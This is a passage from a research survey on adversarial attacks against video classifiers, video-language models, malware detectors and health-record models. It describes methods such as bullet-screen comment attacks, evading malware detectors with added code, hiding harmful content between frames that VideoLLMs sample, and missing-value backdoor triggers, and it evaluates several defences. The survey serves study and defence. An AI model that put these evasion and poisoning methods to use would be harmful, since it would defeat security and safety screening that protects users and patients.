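On some video sites, viewers' comments scroll across the picture as it plays. In *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021) used such comments as a visible alternative to faint perturbations. An image-captioning model writes the comment from the first frame, and four copies drift from right to left. The attacker chooses only the position and transparency of each copy, 12 numbers in all. A small network proposes these values. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the video model's probability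 for the true label falls and a penalty when comments overlap.

The comments covered less than 8 per cent of the picture and fooled three models on 90 to 99.5 per cent of clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, a smaller set of 51 actions. On UCF-101 the attack took 1,673 to 4,273 queries on average. Much of the effect seems to come from the text itself, since random placement with the same number of attempts fooled LRCN on 97.4 per cent of UCF-101 clips, compared with 99.5 per cent for learned placement. Learned placement made more difference on C3D, where it raised the rate from 68.8 to 90.1 per cent.

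Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that smooths regions with abrupt changes in brightness, but the comments still fooled the models on 68 to 94 per cent of clips. They suggest that software which detects and removes text would work better. They also claim that viewers would find the comments unsuspicious, but they based this on a computed map of where people tend to look and did not test it on viewers.

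### Comparing the label with what the frames show

Adversarial training of video models takes a lot of computation, and few researchers have tried it. Most video defences inspect or clean the clip and leave the classifier unchanged. Two early ones make use of the order of frames in time. AdvIT uses optical flow to construct substitute frames and checks whether the classifier's answer changes, while Shuffle puts the frames in random order.

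Mumcu and Yilmaz added a second model instead. Their detector, VLAD, uses CLIP, a public model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP compares 32 frames with the names of all the actions, and VLAD averages the scores and turns them into probabilities p_c. If the classifier's probabilities are p_a, the alarm score is

α = ½ [KL(p_a‖p_c) + KL(p_c‖p_a)],

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the classifier answers "bowling" and CLIP finds that the frames match "writing on board", the score is high. VLAD raises the alarm when it exceeds a threshold set on clean videos.

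Mumcu and Yilmaz measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random attacked clip higher than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). Across 16 combinations of four attacks and four networks, VLAD averaged 0.911 and never fell below 0.837 when it treated the classifier's answer as certain. When it used the classifier's actual probabilities, it averaged 0.736, because flickering and similar attacks produce low-confidence errors, which VLAD scores as less suspicious. Shuffle, adapted into a detector, averaged 0.645, and AdvIT averaged 0.552.

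None of these attacks was adaptive. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker would add a term to the loss that pushes CLIP towards the same wrong label, which is feasible because CLIP is a public neural network whose gradients the attacker can compute. Mumcu and Yilmaz concede that an attack which also fools CLIP could succeed. No other team appears to have published such a test, so nobody knows how far the 0.911 would fall. The clean clips were also limited to those the classifier labelled correctly. When the classifier mislabels a clean clip, CLIP may well disagree and set off a false alarm.

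### Cleaning the clip with a diffusion model

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, ran adaptive attacks on their own defence. VideoPure purifies a clip with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. It moves the clip a few steps towards noise, using the noise predicted for the first frame in all the others, and then removes the noise. At each step it also pushes the result away from the original input while keeping it consistent with the optical flow. The classifier labels all seven intermediate versions, and the most frequent label becomes the final prediction.

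The tests used about 100 clips per dataset, two networks (Non-local and SlowFast) and an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table compares PGD attacks on the classifier alone with adaptive PGD attacks on the classifier and purifier together. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | PGD, classifier only | PGD, adaptive | Lowest of six attacks |
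|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, Non-local | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% |
| UCF-101, SlowFast | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 63.4% |
| Kinetics-400, Non-local | 91% | 90% | 98% | 61% |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 93% | 82% | 91% | 66% |

The adaptive results can't be valid measures of robustness. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as much damage as one who doesn't, yet adaptive PGD did less in all four cases. On the Non-local network, accuracy was higher under adaptive attack than on clean clips. On UCF-101 it stayed at 100 per cent under adaptive attack when the budget rose to 16/255, while accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 94.1 to 73.3 per cent. At the same budget, a transfer attack by someone who knew neither the network nor the defence left an average accuracy of 50.8 per cent.

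This pattern is a typical sign of gradient masking, where a defence makes the attacker's gradients useless but adversarial examples still exist. The design makes masking more likely because Jiang, Chen and colleagues intended the voting to trap the attacker's search in a local optimum. Their adaptive PGD also only approximated the gradient, by assuming the purifier returned its input unchanged. DiffAttack, which computes the gradient more accurately, reduced accuracy on UCF-101 to 89.1 per cent for the Non-local network and 63.4 per cent for SlowFast.

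The last column of the table is therefore more informative than the adaptive one, though still only an upper bound. By the same measure, DiffPure, an image purifier that they adapted to video, kept 40 to 54 per cent, so VideoPure may be a real improvement. They also ran AutoAttack adaptively on 30 clips, and VideoPure classified 22 correctly (73.3 per cent), compared with 8 for DiffPure. With so few clips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for VideoPure runs from roughly 54 to 88 per cent. One part of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours for a single video, which helps explain why strong tests are rare in this field. No independent adaptive re-test of VideoPure seems to have appeared by December 2026. Square Attack needs no gradient, so running it on all the clips would be an obvious next test.

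### Models that answer questions about videos

Recent work has moved to video-language models, which answer questions about a video. *CAVALRY-V*, a 2025 attack, trains a generator to produce the perturbations. Its stated rationale is that older video attacks were designed for classifiers and don't disrupt the link between vision and language. The evidence on pixel perturbations is mixed. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) perturbed a few key frames per video. ShareGPT4Video-8B's accuracy fell from 43 to 24 per cent and LLaVA-Video-7B's from 66 to 49, while VideoLLaMA3-7B's stayed at 66, perhaps only because this attack was too weak.

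*VidDoS* (2026) tested attacks meant to make video models waste computation. It found that faint perturbations computed frame by frame had almost no effect, and attributes this to the way these models average and compress frames. A concentrated patch survived the compression and lengthened Video-LLaVA's answers from about 31 to 463 tokens. Among defences, *FrameShield* (2025), a detector of unusual events in surveillance video, stayed robust under 1,000 steps of PGD, while two detectors based on language models degraded badly. Its developers ran that test themselves, and there seems to be no independent test here either.

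Attackers may not need perturbations to fool VideoLLMs. These models process only a sample of a video's frames to save computation, so a short violent scene can fall between the sampled frames. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested VideoPure and ten image defences against five attacks that hide harmful content in this way or lay it visibly over every frame. They used only videos that had fooled the undefended model. With VideoPure, the models detected the harmful content in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 4.2 per cent for the image defences.

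This was an independent test of VideoPure, but it used a threat model that VideoPure wasn't designed for. The 32 sampled frames may be seconds apart, so the optical flow between them doesn't correspond to real motion. Cleaning also can't restore frames the model never received. Even when the harmful content was in every frame, the models often lost it while compressing the picture. Switching off the compression raised detection from 4.8 to 11.0 per cent, averaged over the two defences that had done best against these overlays.

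## Attacks on malware detectors, where the altered program must still run

Changing a few bytes of a program can stop it from running, whereas an image with altered pixels is still a valid image. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, see this as the main difference between attacks on malware detectors and attacks on image models. But malware authors also have more freedom in one way, because hardly anyone looks at a program's bytes and they can add a great deal to the file. A norm budget, which limits the size of the change, therefore doesn't measure what the attacker can do or must avoid.

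### How detectors turn a program into features

Traditional antivirus software compares files with a database of signatures of known malware. Machine-learning detectors look for patterns that new malware shares with old malware. Most modern antivirus products, including Windows Defender and Avast, use machine learning, according to Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam.

A static detector examines a file without running it. DREBIN, a 2014 Android detector that researchers often attack, represents an app as a list of thousands of 1s and 0s, each showing whether the app contains a particular item, such as a permission, network address or function call. A linear model then adds up the weights of the items present. MaMaDroid, another Android detector, maps how the parts of an app call one another and uses the frequencies of these calls as features. MalConv is a neural network that reads the first two megabytes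 of a Windows program as raw bytes. Static analysis is fast, but malware authors can disguise what their code does by rewriting it.

A behavioural detector runs a program in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and records what the program does. The record is often a list of API calls, which are requests the program makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. The model receives the calls in the order they occurred.

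A malware detector uses software, φ, to turn a program z into its features, x = φ(z). An attacker on an image network can follow the gradient back to the pixels, but for programs φ is usually neither differentiable nor invertible, so the gradient stops at the features. PGD may return a feature vector that the model labels benign although no working program has those features. For example, changing a feature from 1 to 0 may require deleting a function that the malware needs, and a vector may contain a function call without the library that the call depends on. Researchers call the difficulty of turning features back into a working program the inverse-mapping problem. A feature-space attack changes only the feature vector, while a problem-space attack produces an actual program.

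### What a working attack must satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave problem-space attacks a general formalism. The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to the program z, and the result T(z) must meet four constraints:

- Available transformations. The attacker can use only changes that software can make automatically. Many attacks only add code.
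- Preserved behaviour. The altered program must still do what the original did. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so the formalism requires both to give the same results on a chosen set of tests.
- Plausibility. The program must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing. The change must survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code. One earlier attack added declarations that the app never used, and a defender could simply strip them out.

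For images, a norm budget stands in for both preserved meaning and plausibility. Programs have no such single number.

The attacker also has to deal with side effects. Adding a function call may require valid arguments, further code and new declarations, each of which can change other features. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η stands for these side-effect features, the detector receives

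φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Let h be the detector's score, with malicious programs above zero. The attacker then tries to

minimise h(x + δ + η) over all sequences T that meet the four constraints.

The attacker usually can't calculate the side effects, η, in advance, because the same added code can affect different programs differently. Instead, the attacker can compute a promising feature vector and search for transformations that produce something close to it, or transform the program repeatedly and keep the changes that lower the detector's score.

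Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack is possible only if a feature-space attack is possible under the feature constraints that follow from the four constraints above. A defender who proves that no permitted feature change fools the detector has therefore also proved that no real program the attacker could build will fool it. The converse doesn't always hold, because a feature vector that fools the detector may not match any real program. They also prove that it does hold if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, without side effects. This is roughly true of images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently.

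### A toy detector

Take a detector with six features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score

h = 1.8x₁ + x₂ − 0.9x₃ − 0.8x₄ − 0.6x₅ + 0.5x₆ − 1.2.

The malware has features 1 and 2 and needs both to work. The attacker can add features 3, 4 and 5, but their only code for adding feature 4 also adds feature 6.

| Features present | Score | Label | Can the attacker build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
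| 1, 2 (the original) | 1.6 | malicious | it already exists |
| 2 | −0.2 | benign | no, the malware would stop working |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.1 | benign | no, feature 6 is missing |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.4 | malicious | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.7 | benign | no, feature 6 is missing |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | −0.2 | benign | yes |

Adding features 3 and 4 barely crosses the boundary in feature space, and the side effect pushes the real program back to the malicious side. Adding all three features gives a margin of 0.7, enough to offset the 0.5 that feature 6 adds. An attacker who expects side effects therefore has a reason to go well past the boundary, as does one who relies on transfer. Side effects can also help the attacker if the extra features have negative weights.

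### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. The attacker knew everything about the detector but could only add code, which came from benign apps and never ran. The targets were DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that limits the weight of any single feature so that an attacker has to change more features.

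Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps (90 per cent), while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69 per cent). Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their own version of Sec-SVM, which was harder to train well.

The attack fooled both detectors with every altered app it built. Errors in the code-insertion software stopped the attack from building 10 to 15 per cent of the apps aimed at DREBIN and 20 to 27 per cent of those aimed at Sec-SVM. With these failures counted, the attack succeeded for 73 to 90 per cent of the malware that the detectors had caught. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

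Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading DREBIN, as Sec-SVM's designers intended. But the altered apps were close to those that evaded DREBIN in size and similar statistics, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. One piece of added code can change many features at once, so counting changed features overstated Sec-SVM's protection.

The evidence that the malware still worked is mostly indirect. The added code never ran, so it should not have affected the original functions. Pierazzi and colleagues also installed and started the apps on an emulator, but they did not test every function.

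### Evading a behavioural detector

Code that never runs can't fool a behavioural detector, because it leaves no trace in the sandbox. The attacker has to add API calls that the program makes when it runs, without disturbing its other calls. The program may also behave differently on each run, depending on the network, the timing of its parts and what else the computer is doing, so added calls positioned to suit one recording may end up in the wrong places in the next.

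*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on Windows malware detectors that examine a recording of the calls a program makes as it runs. The attack adapts FGSM to sequences, using the gradient to choose where an extra call would affect the score most and which of the available harmless calls would best follow the gradient's direction. It then alters the program to make the extra calls, runs it again and checks the new recording. Because a program's behaviour can vary between runs, the attack either uses the longest of several recordings or searches for additions that work on several recordings together.

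On the recorded sequences alone, Tarallo succeeded 97 to 99 per cent of the time and added 27 to 30 calls on average, compared with 202 to 252 for an earlier attack. The detector was fragile even to random additions, which succeeded for about 27 per cent of sequences when they could lengthen the sequence by at most 20 per cent, and for 70 per cent when the limit was 70 per cent.

The results for real programs varied more. The table gives the share of new runs that a white-box attack got past the detector.

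| Limit on added calls and programs included | Longest recording | Several recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, programs with only a few kinds of call available to add | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| 5%, all programs | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| 20%, all programs | 56.9% | 74.7% |
| 120%, all programs | 57.0% | 64.8% |

The abstract's "up to 99%" for real programs comes from the top left figure, 72 of 73 runs. Digregorio and colleagues ran each altered program five times, so those 73 runs probably cover only about 15 programs. Higher limits did not help, partly because a longer list of additions is more likely to go wrong when the program's behaviour changes. Searching over several recordings was more reliable in every case except the easiest.

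In black-box tests, Tarallo computed its additions on one detector and tried them on another, and succeeded 47 to 63 per cent of the time. This is little evidence about detectors in use, because the second detector failed to recognise the original malware in the test sets at its recommended setting, which gives false alarms on 0.1 per cent of benign programs. Digregorio and colleagues had to loosen the setting until the detector flagged 10 to 32.5 per cent of benign programs. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, even the lower rate means about 100 false alarms for each correct alarm.

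They also compared the calls the malware made before and after the change, and found that it had kept its behaviour in 89 per cent of cases. They regard this as a lower bound, since some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

### A learned attack policy

Most malware attacks start from scratch with every program. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an attacker that reuses what it has learned. The attacker is black-box, meaning it receives only the target's label, malicious or benign. It is trained by reinforcement learning on a surrogate detector. At each step, it either adds a piece of benign code to the app or submits the app to the detector. It receives a large reward for a benign label and loses a point for each addition and each detected submission, so it learns which additions to make and when a query is worthwhile.

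They tested it on seven Android detectors, each with three sets of features, using a dataset of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. The surrogate and the target never shared training data, and they often also differed in design, features or training year. Every attack could use the same pieces of code and make at most 20 queries per app.

| Attack | Success, matching surrogate | Success, all 1,764 pairings | Average queries, all pairings |
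|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The random attacker reached 59.4 per cent, so much of REPLICANT's success comes from the added code and repeated attempts. Learning contributes about 19 points. REPLICANT can also adjust to the target's outputs. When McFadden and colleagues submitted apps that had already fooled the surrogate, without adjusting them, only 43.3 per cent fooled the target. REPLICANT exceeded that rate within three queries on average.

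These percentages cover only malware that every detector in the comparison had caught before the attack. McFadden and colleagues calculated the results from each piece of code's known effect on the features, so the figures probably don't include failures to build an app. Such failures can be common. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), a project on Windows malware, reports recurring trouble getting attack tools to work reliably.

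### Retraining on altered programs

In one form of adversarial training, a defender adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrains the detector. Most defenders would prefer to train on altered feature vectors because they are much easier to produce than altered working programs. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, tested whether training on feature vectors is enough. They used about 75,000 benign and 5,700 malicious Android apps, retrained three detectors on either feature-space or problem-space attacks, and tested them on 100 malicious apps altered in the problem space. The table gives the share of altered apps detected.

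| Detector and kind of change | Before retraining | After feature-space retraining | After retraining on the same kind of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, changes to the code | 65% | 69–80% | 90% |
| DREBIN, changes to declared permissions | 42% | 53–55% | 88% |
| Neural version of DREBIN, changes to the code | 77% | 74–78% | 80% |
| Neural version of DREBIN, changes to declared permissions | 61% | 50–62% | 88% |
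| MaMaDroid, random restructuring | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid, restructuring guided by statistics | 0% | 0% | 96% |

With only 100 test apps, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap for MaMaDroid is clear. Restructuring an app moves values between features in ways that depend on how the app is built. The feature-space attacks produced nothing similar, so retraining on them prepared the detector for changes that real attackers don't make. In one case, feature-space retraining lowered detection by 11 points.

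Retraining on one real attack often helped against others, especially when both changed the same part of the app. After retraining on either kind of restructuring, MaMaDroid resisted both. But retraining the neural version of DREBIN on changes to the code reduced its detection of altered permissions by 5 to 7 points. The detectors remained about as accurate on unaltered apps, with an AUC above 0.99 for both versions of DREBIN and above 0.90 for MaMaDroid. Berger and colleagues tested attackers who knew only the detector's features and did not adapt to the retraining, so the results show protection only against fixed attacks.

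McFadden and colleagues ran a harder test, with white-box attacks on the retrained detectors. They ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining, using altered apps from either REPLICANT or the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. The F1 score in the table combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Retraining | REPLICANT's success | Greedy attack's success | F1 in the first month |
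|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported in this comparison | not reported in this comparison | 80.4 |
| With the greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |
| With REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |

The greedy attack keeps choosing similar additions, so a detector trained on it learns to resist only those. REPLICANT tries many combinations while learning, and the defender can train on all the successful ones. Detectors varied widely around the averages. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost only 1.5 points of F1 and then resisted both attacks at least 96 per cent of the time. Sec-SVM lost almost 18 points. F1 combines false alarms and missed malware into one score, so a security team can't work out from these figures how many extra alarms to expect.

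This protection depends heavily on knowing what the attacker can add. When McFadden and colleagues retrained detectors with half of the available pieces of code, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time using that half, but 91.3 per cent of the time when it could use all of them. This is the most serious limit on the result, because a defender cannot list every piece of benign code that an attacker might use.

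Malware also changes over time without any deliberate attack on the model. The original detectors' F1 averaged only 26.7 over three years. Monthly updates with newly labelled apps raised it to 49.8, but REPLICANT still succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. Adding a round of attack and retraining to each update kept F1 at 49.0 and reduced white-box success to 0.6 per cent. However, the attacker in this test kept using its original policy. Such a fixed attacker succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against detectors that had been retrained once and never updated, but an attacker that could train against those detectors succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time. The 0.6 per cent would probably also rise if the attacker learned from each update.

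Evidence from other detectors is mixed. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* also found that correctly labelled adversarial samples in the training data reduced evasion. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that adjust to changing malware and found that adversarial training was essential against PGD on the features. Against an attack on the program files, adversarial training brought only marginal gains and severely harmed detection of unaltered malware. The undefended detector already resisted that attack surprisingly well, which probably left little to gain. Even so, the result suggests that retraining on real programs can make a detector worse at catching unaltered malware.

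### Combining several detectors

An ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, can resist one attack but still be fooled by another. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested ensembles on security data. On network traffic, one score-based attack fooled a single decision tree 99.7 per cent of the time but a tree ensemble only 50.9 per cent. HopSkipJump, which needs only the label, fooled the same tree ensemble 99.7 per cent of the time and an ensemble of trees and neural networks 96.6 per cent.

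Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker combine several methods, weighting each to suit the target. This attack succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble, on both network traffic and spam. They did not run it against ensembles of malware detectors, so the result is only indirect evidence about those. They tested actual program files only against MalConv, whose detection rate fell from 84.5 to 29.5 per cent under the strongest attack. Adversarial training worked better than ensembles on their feature data and barely affected the detection of unaltered samples, but it mainly protected against the attack used in training.

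### Detectors that ignore reassuring features

Attacks that add benign code work because some features lower the score. A monotonic detector has no such features, so adding anything can only raise the score or leave it unchanged:

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, then h(x′) ≥ h(x).

For a linear model, this means no weight is negative. If the detector catches the original malware, it also catches every version that differs only by added features. Pierazzi and colleagues' first result extends this guarantee from feature vectors to real programs.

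The toy detector also shows the drawback. If the defender replaces its three negative weights with zero, nothing the attacker adds can bring the score below 1.6. But a benign app with features 1, 3 and 4, which used to score −1.1, now scores 0.6 and triggers a false alarm. The defender can clear this app by subtracting 2 instead of 1.2, but the detector will then miss malware that has only feature 1, which it used to catch.

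Real detectors have had the same difficulty. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware that caught 13 per cent less malware on average and raised many false alarms. Its developers also had to select by hand the features that attackers would find hard to change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) also builds on monotonicity and notes that earlier monotonic models lost significant detection performance.

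Monotonicity does not protect a detector from attacks that remove or hide features, and Berger and colleagues tested several such attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could succeed by starting with a benign app and adding a minimal amount of malicious code.

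## Attacks on health-record and medical-image models

Researchers have trained models to predict from a patient's record whether the patient will die in hospital, develop a disease or need urgent treatment. An attacker who alters such a record must make sure it still describes a patient who could exist, much as a malware author must make sure an altered program still works. The record is harder to check, because a tester can run the program, but it takes a clinician to judge whether a set of diagnoses makes sense. Most researchers use numerical measures instead, and some of these let through changes that a doctor would probably notice.

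### How a model receives a record

Intensive-care records consist largely of measurements over time, such as heart rate and blood tests. Software arranges them in a grid with one row per type of measurement and one column per hour, and fills in a value where staff took no measurement. Most of the experiments on this data use MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

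Records that span years are usually lists of visits. Each visit contains codes for diagnoses, often from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), and sometimes codes for drugs. A code is either present or absent, so the smallest possible change to a record is one whole code.

An image attacker usually spreads a faint change over many pixels. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes little sense for a health record, because many simultaneous changes can suggest diseases the patient never had. For example, adding both high blood pressure and heart failure makes the record describe a heart patient. The changed values also have to be consistent with one another. Blood acidity depends on the ratio of bicarbonate to carbon dioxide, so altering only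 one of these three values can produce a result that no patient could have.

### Altering laboratory values

Sun and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on 37,559 MIMIC-III records to predict death in hospital. Each record had 19 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 912 numbers, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processed the hours in order. It identified 81 per cent of the patients who died, but only 41 per cent of the patients it predicted would die did so.

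If X is the original record and X̃ the altered one, the attack looks for

minimise max( Z(X̃)ᵧ − Z(X̃)ₜ, −κ ) + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁,

where Zᵧ is the logit of the label the model gives now and Zₜ that of the opposite label. The first term is the Carlini-Wagner loss. The second, the L1 norm, adds up the sizes of all the changes, and λ sets how heavily they count.

This penalty produces sparse changes because, after each gradient step, the attacker moves every change towards zero by λ and removes any change smaller than λ. Only entries that strongly affect the prediction stay changed. With λ = 0.05, a change of 0.12 shrinks to 0.07 and a change of 0.03 disappears.

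Different values of λ give different successful attacks on the same patient. Sun and colleagues pick the one with the lowest

D = √(m² + 2p²),

where m is the largest single change and p the share of entries changed. An attack that changes 3 per cent of the entries by up to 0.15 scores 0.16. One that changes 20 per cent of them by up to 0.05 scores 0.29, so the sparser attack wins despite its larger changes.

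The attack changed the prediction to death for more than half of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted. To do this, it altered about 3 per cent of the entries, or 27 numbers, by less than 0.15 each. Changing a prediction of death to survival was harder. The limit of 0.15 is not tiny, since it would allow a change of 15 beats per minute if heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140.

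Sun and colleagues wanted their attack to identify measurements that clinicians should double-check. They gave each measurement a susceptibility score based on how often and how strongly the attack altered it. Sodium, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate ranked highest for changing a prediction of survival to one of death, though their scores were too close to separate reliably. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranked highest for the reverse change. Measurements from recent hours mattered more than earlier ones. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records* later pursued the same aim with an attack that uses the order of events in the record.

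These scores probably do not show where ordinary measurement errors do the most harm. The attack coordinates its changes so that they all push the prediction the same way, while accidental errors mostly cancel, as in the linear model worked by hand earlier. The attack also treats the 19 measurements as independent, although three of them, blood acidity, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide, depend on one another. Sun and colleagues filled missing values with the patient's average, so some of the altered entries may be averages rather than measurements that someone could repeat.

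### Altering diagnosis and drug codes

A toy record with two visits shows why counting changed codes is a poor test of plausibility. At both visits the patient has type 2 diabetes (weight 0.8) and chronic airway obstruction (0.9), and at the second also back pain (0.1). The model adds up the weights, counts the first visit at half, subtracts 2.35 and predicts heart failure if the result is above zero:

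½(0.8 + 0.9) + (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1) − 2.35 = 0.30.

The attacker can use two related codes, type 1 diabetes (0.3) and chronic bronchitis (0.5).

| Change | Score | Heart failure predicted? | Does the record still make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| Obstruction becomes bronchitis, visit 1 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
| Obstruction becomes bronchitis, visit 2 | −0.10 | no | yes |
| Type 2 becomes type 1 diabetes, visit 2 | −0.20 | no | no, the visits contradict each other |
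| Type 2 becomes type 1 diabetes, both visits | −0.45 | no | yes, but this takes two changes |
| Delete obstruction, visit 2 | −0.60 | no | doubtful, a chronic disease has vanished |

An attacker who can change only one code and considers only the model's score would delete the lung disease code, or swap the diabetes code if deletions are forbidden. Both changes are less believable than the bronchitis swap. A tight limit on changes can even lead to contradictory records, because keeping the visits consistent may require changing the same code several times.

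*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, the first attack on coded health records collected over time. LAVA uses the model's gradients and attention weights to find the few features that matter most, then changes whether they are recorded as present or absent. It reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08, where 1 is perfect. This measure combines the share of sick patients the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

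*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) needs only the model's output score. It can replace up to five codes, spread over at most 20 visits, and each substitute must come from the same diagnostic category as the original. Reinforcement learning selects the codes to replace, and the attack then tries up to ten substitutes for each and keeps the one that moves the score most. In the paper's example, three replacements lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One of them changed low back pain to a neck complaint, so a substitute from the same category can still be a different condition.

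They tested the attack on three models, using insurance claims for three diseases. The table shows the percentage of all test patients for whom the attack succeeded, which equals the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Disease | HiTANet | Retain | SAnD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.05% | 8.98% | 3.46% | 11.83% |
| Kidney disease | 21.89% | 8.84% | 12.93% | 14.55% |
| Dementia | 26.83% | 14.68% | 4.40% | 15.30% |

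Replacing codes at random succeeded only about 1 per cent of the time, so the choice of codes matters a great deal. The reinforcement learning matters less, since an existing attack on text classifiers averaged 10.5 to 14.9 per cent under the same limits. On Retain, MedAttacker did worse than LAVA for heart and kidney disease but better for dementia, even though LAVA could use the model's gradients. All these rates are low compared with those of attacks on undefended image models, which usually succeed nearly every time. The rates rise when the attacker may replace more codes. Allowing 15 replacements instead of five raised the rate for heart failure on HiTANet to 30.5 per cent.

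Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models from Transformers because SAnD, which uses that architecture, resisted attacks best for heart failure and dementia. But in their kidney-disease results, SAnD lost more accuracy than Retain, a recurrent model, which counts against the recommendation.

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, let the attacker add, remove or replace both diagnosis and drug codes. Their targets were survival models, which rank patients by how soon an event will occur, in this case acute kidney injury. The attack enforces similarity in three ways:

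- A new code must belong to the same group as an existing one in the medical classification.
- The two codes must also occur together often enough in real records (a conditional probability above 0.75), which would rule out the diabetes swap in the toy record.
- A neural network turns the whole record into a list of numbers before and after the attack, and the two lists must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

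The c-index, the usual measure of a survival model, is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack reduced the c-index of one model, DeepSurv, from 0.693 to 0.057, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. The c-indexes of three other models also fell below 0.09.

These figures assume an attacker who edits the records of all 3,549 test patients and knows which of them went on to develop kidney injury, and when. The attack shortens the predicted time to injury for patients with no recorded injury (84 per cent of the total) and lengthens it for many of the others. When the test included only patients with a recorded injury, DeepSurv's score fell less, from 0.550 to 0.413, but the scores of two of the other models still fell steeply.

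The similarity rules also allow larger changes than they seem to. In the one case that Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues describe in detail, the attack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes and cut the predicted time by 28 per cent, but the similarity was still 0.96. The diagnosis that the attack added most often, in 12.4 per cent of cases, was a heart attack, which a doctor would be unlikely to consider a small change to a patient's history.

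Attackers can also target the step that produces the codes. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020) altered clinical notes with misspellings such as "hypertnesion" and "migranes". In one example, diabetes and a urinary infection replaced two codes for chronic kidney disease among the model's five most likely codes. A human reader would easily understand the misspelled words, so these examples keep their meaning better than most altered code lists do.

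### Backdoors hidden in missing values

A backdoor attacker also tampers with the training data. An early backdoor for MIMIC-III models hid its trigger in the measured values and averaged 97 per cent success across three kinds of model after poisoning under 5 per cent of the records. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, instead used the pattern of missing measurements as the trigger.

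Many medical models receive a second grid, called a mask, with a 1 where staff took a measurement and a 0 where software filled the gap. The mask helps the model because the decision to order a test is itself informative. In the data that Joe and colleagues used, the mask had 48 by 17 cells, and on average 57 per cent of the cells in such records are missing. The attacker chooses one pattern of gaps, imposes it on a few training records by deleting or filling in values, and reverses their labels. The model then gives the attacker's chosen prediction for a later patient whose record has the same pattern. To make the pattern look natural, Joe and colleagues generated it with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to produce new examples that resemble real ones.

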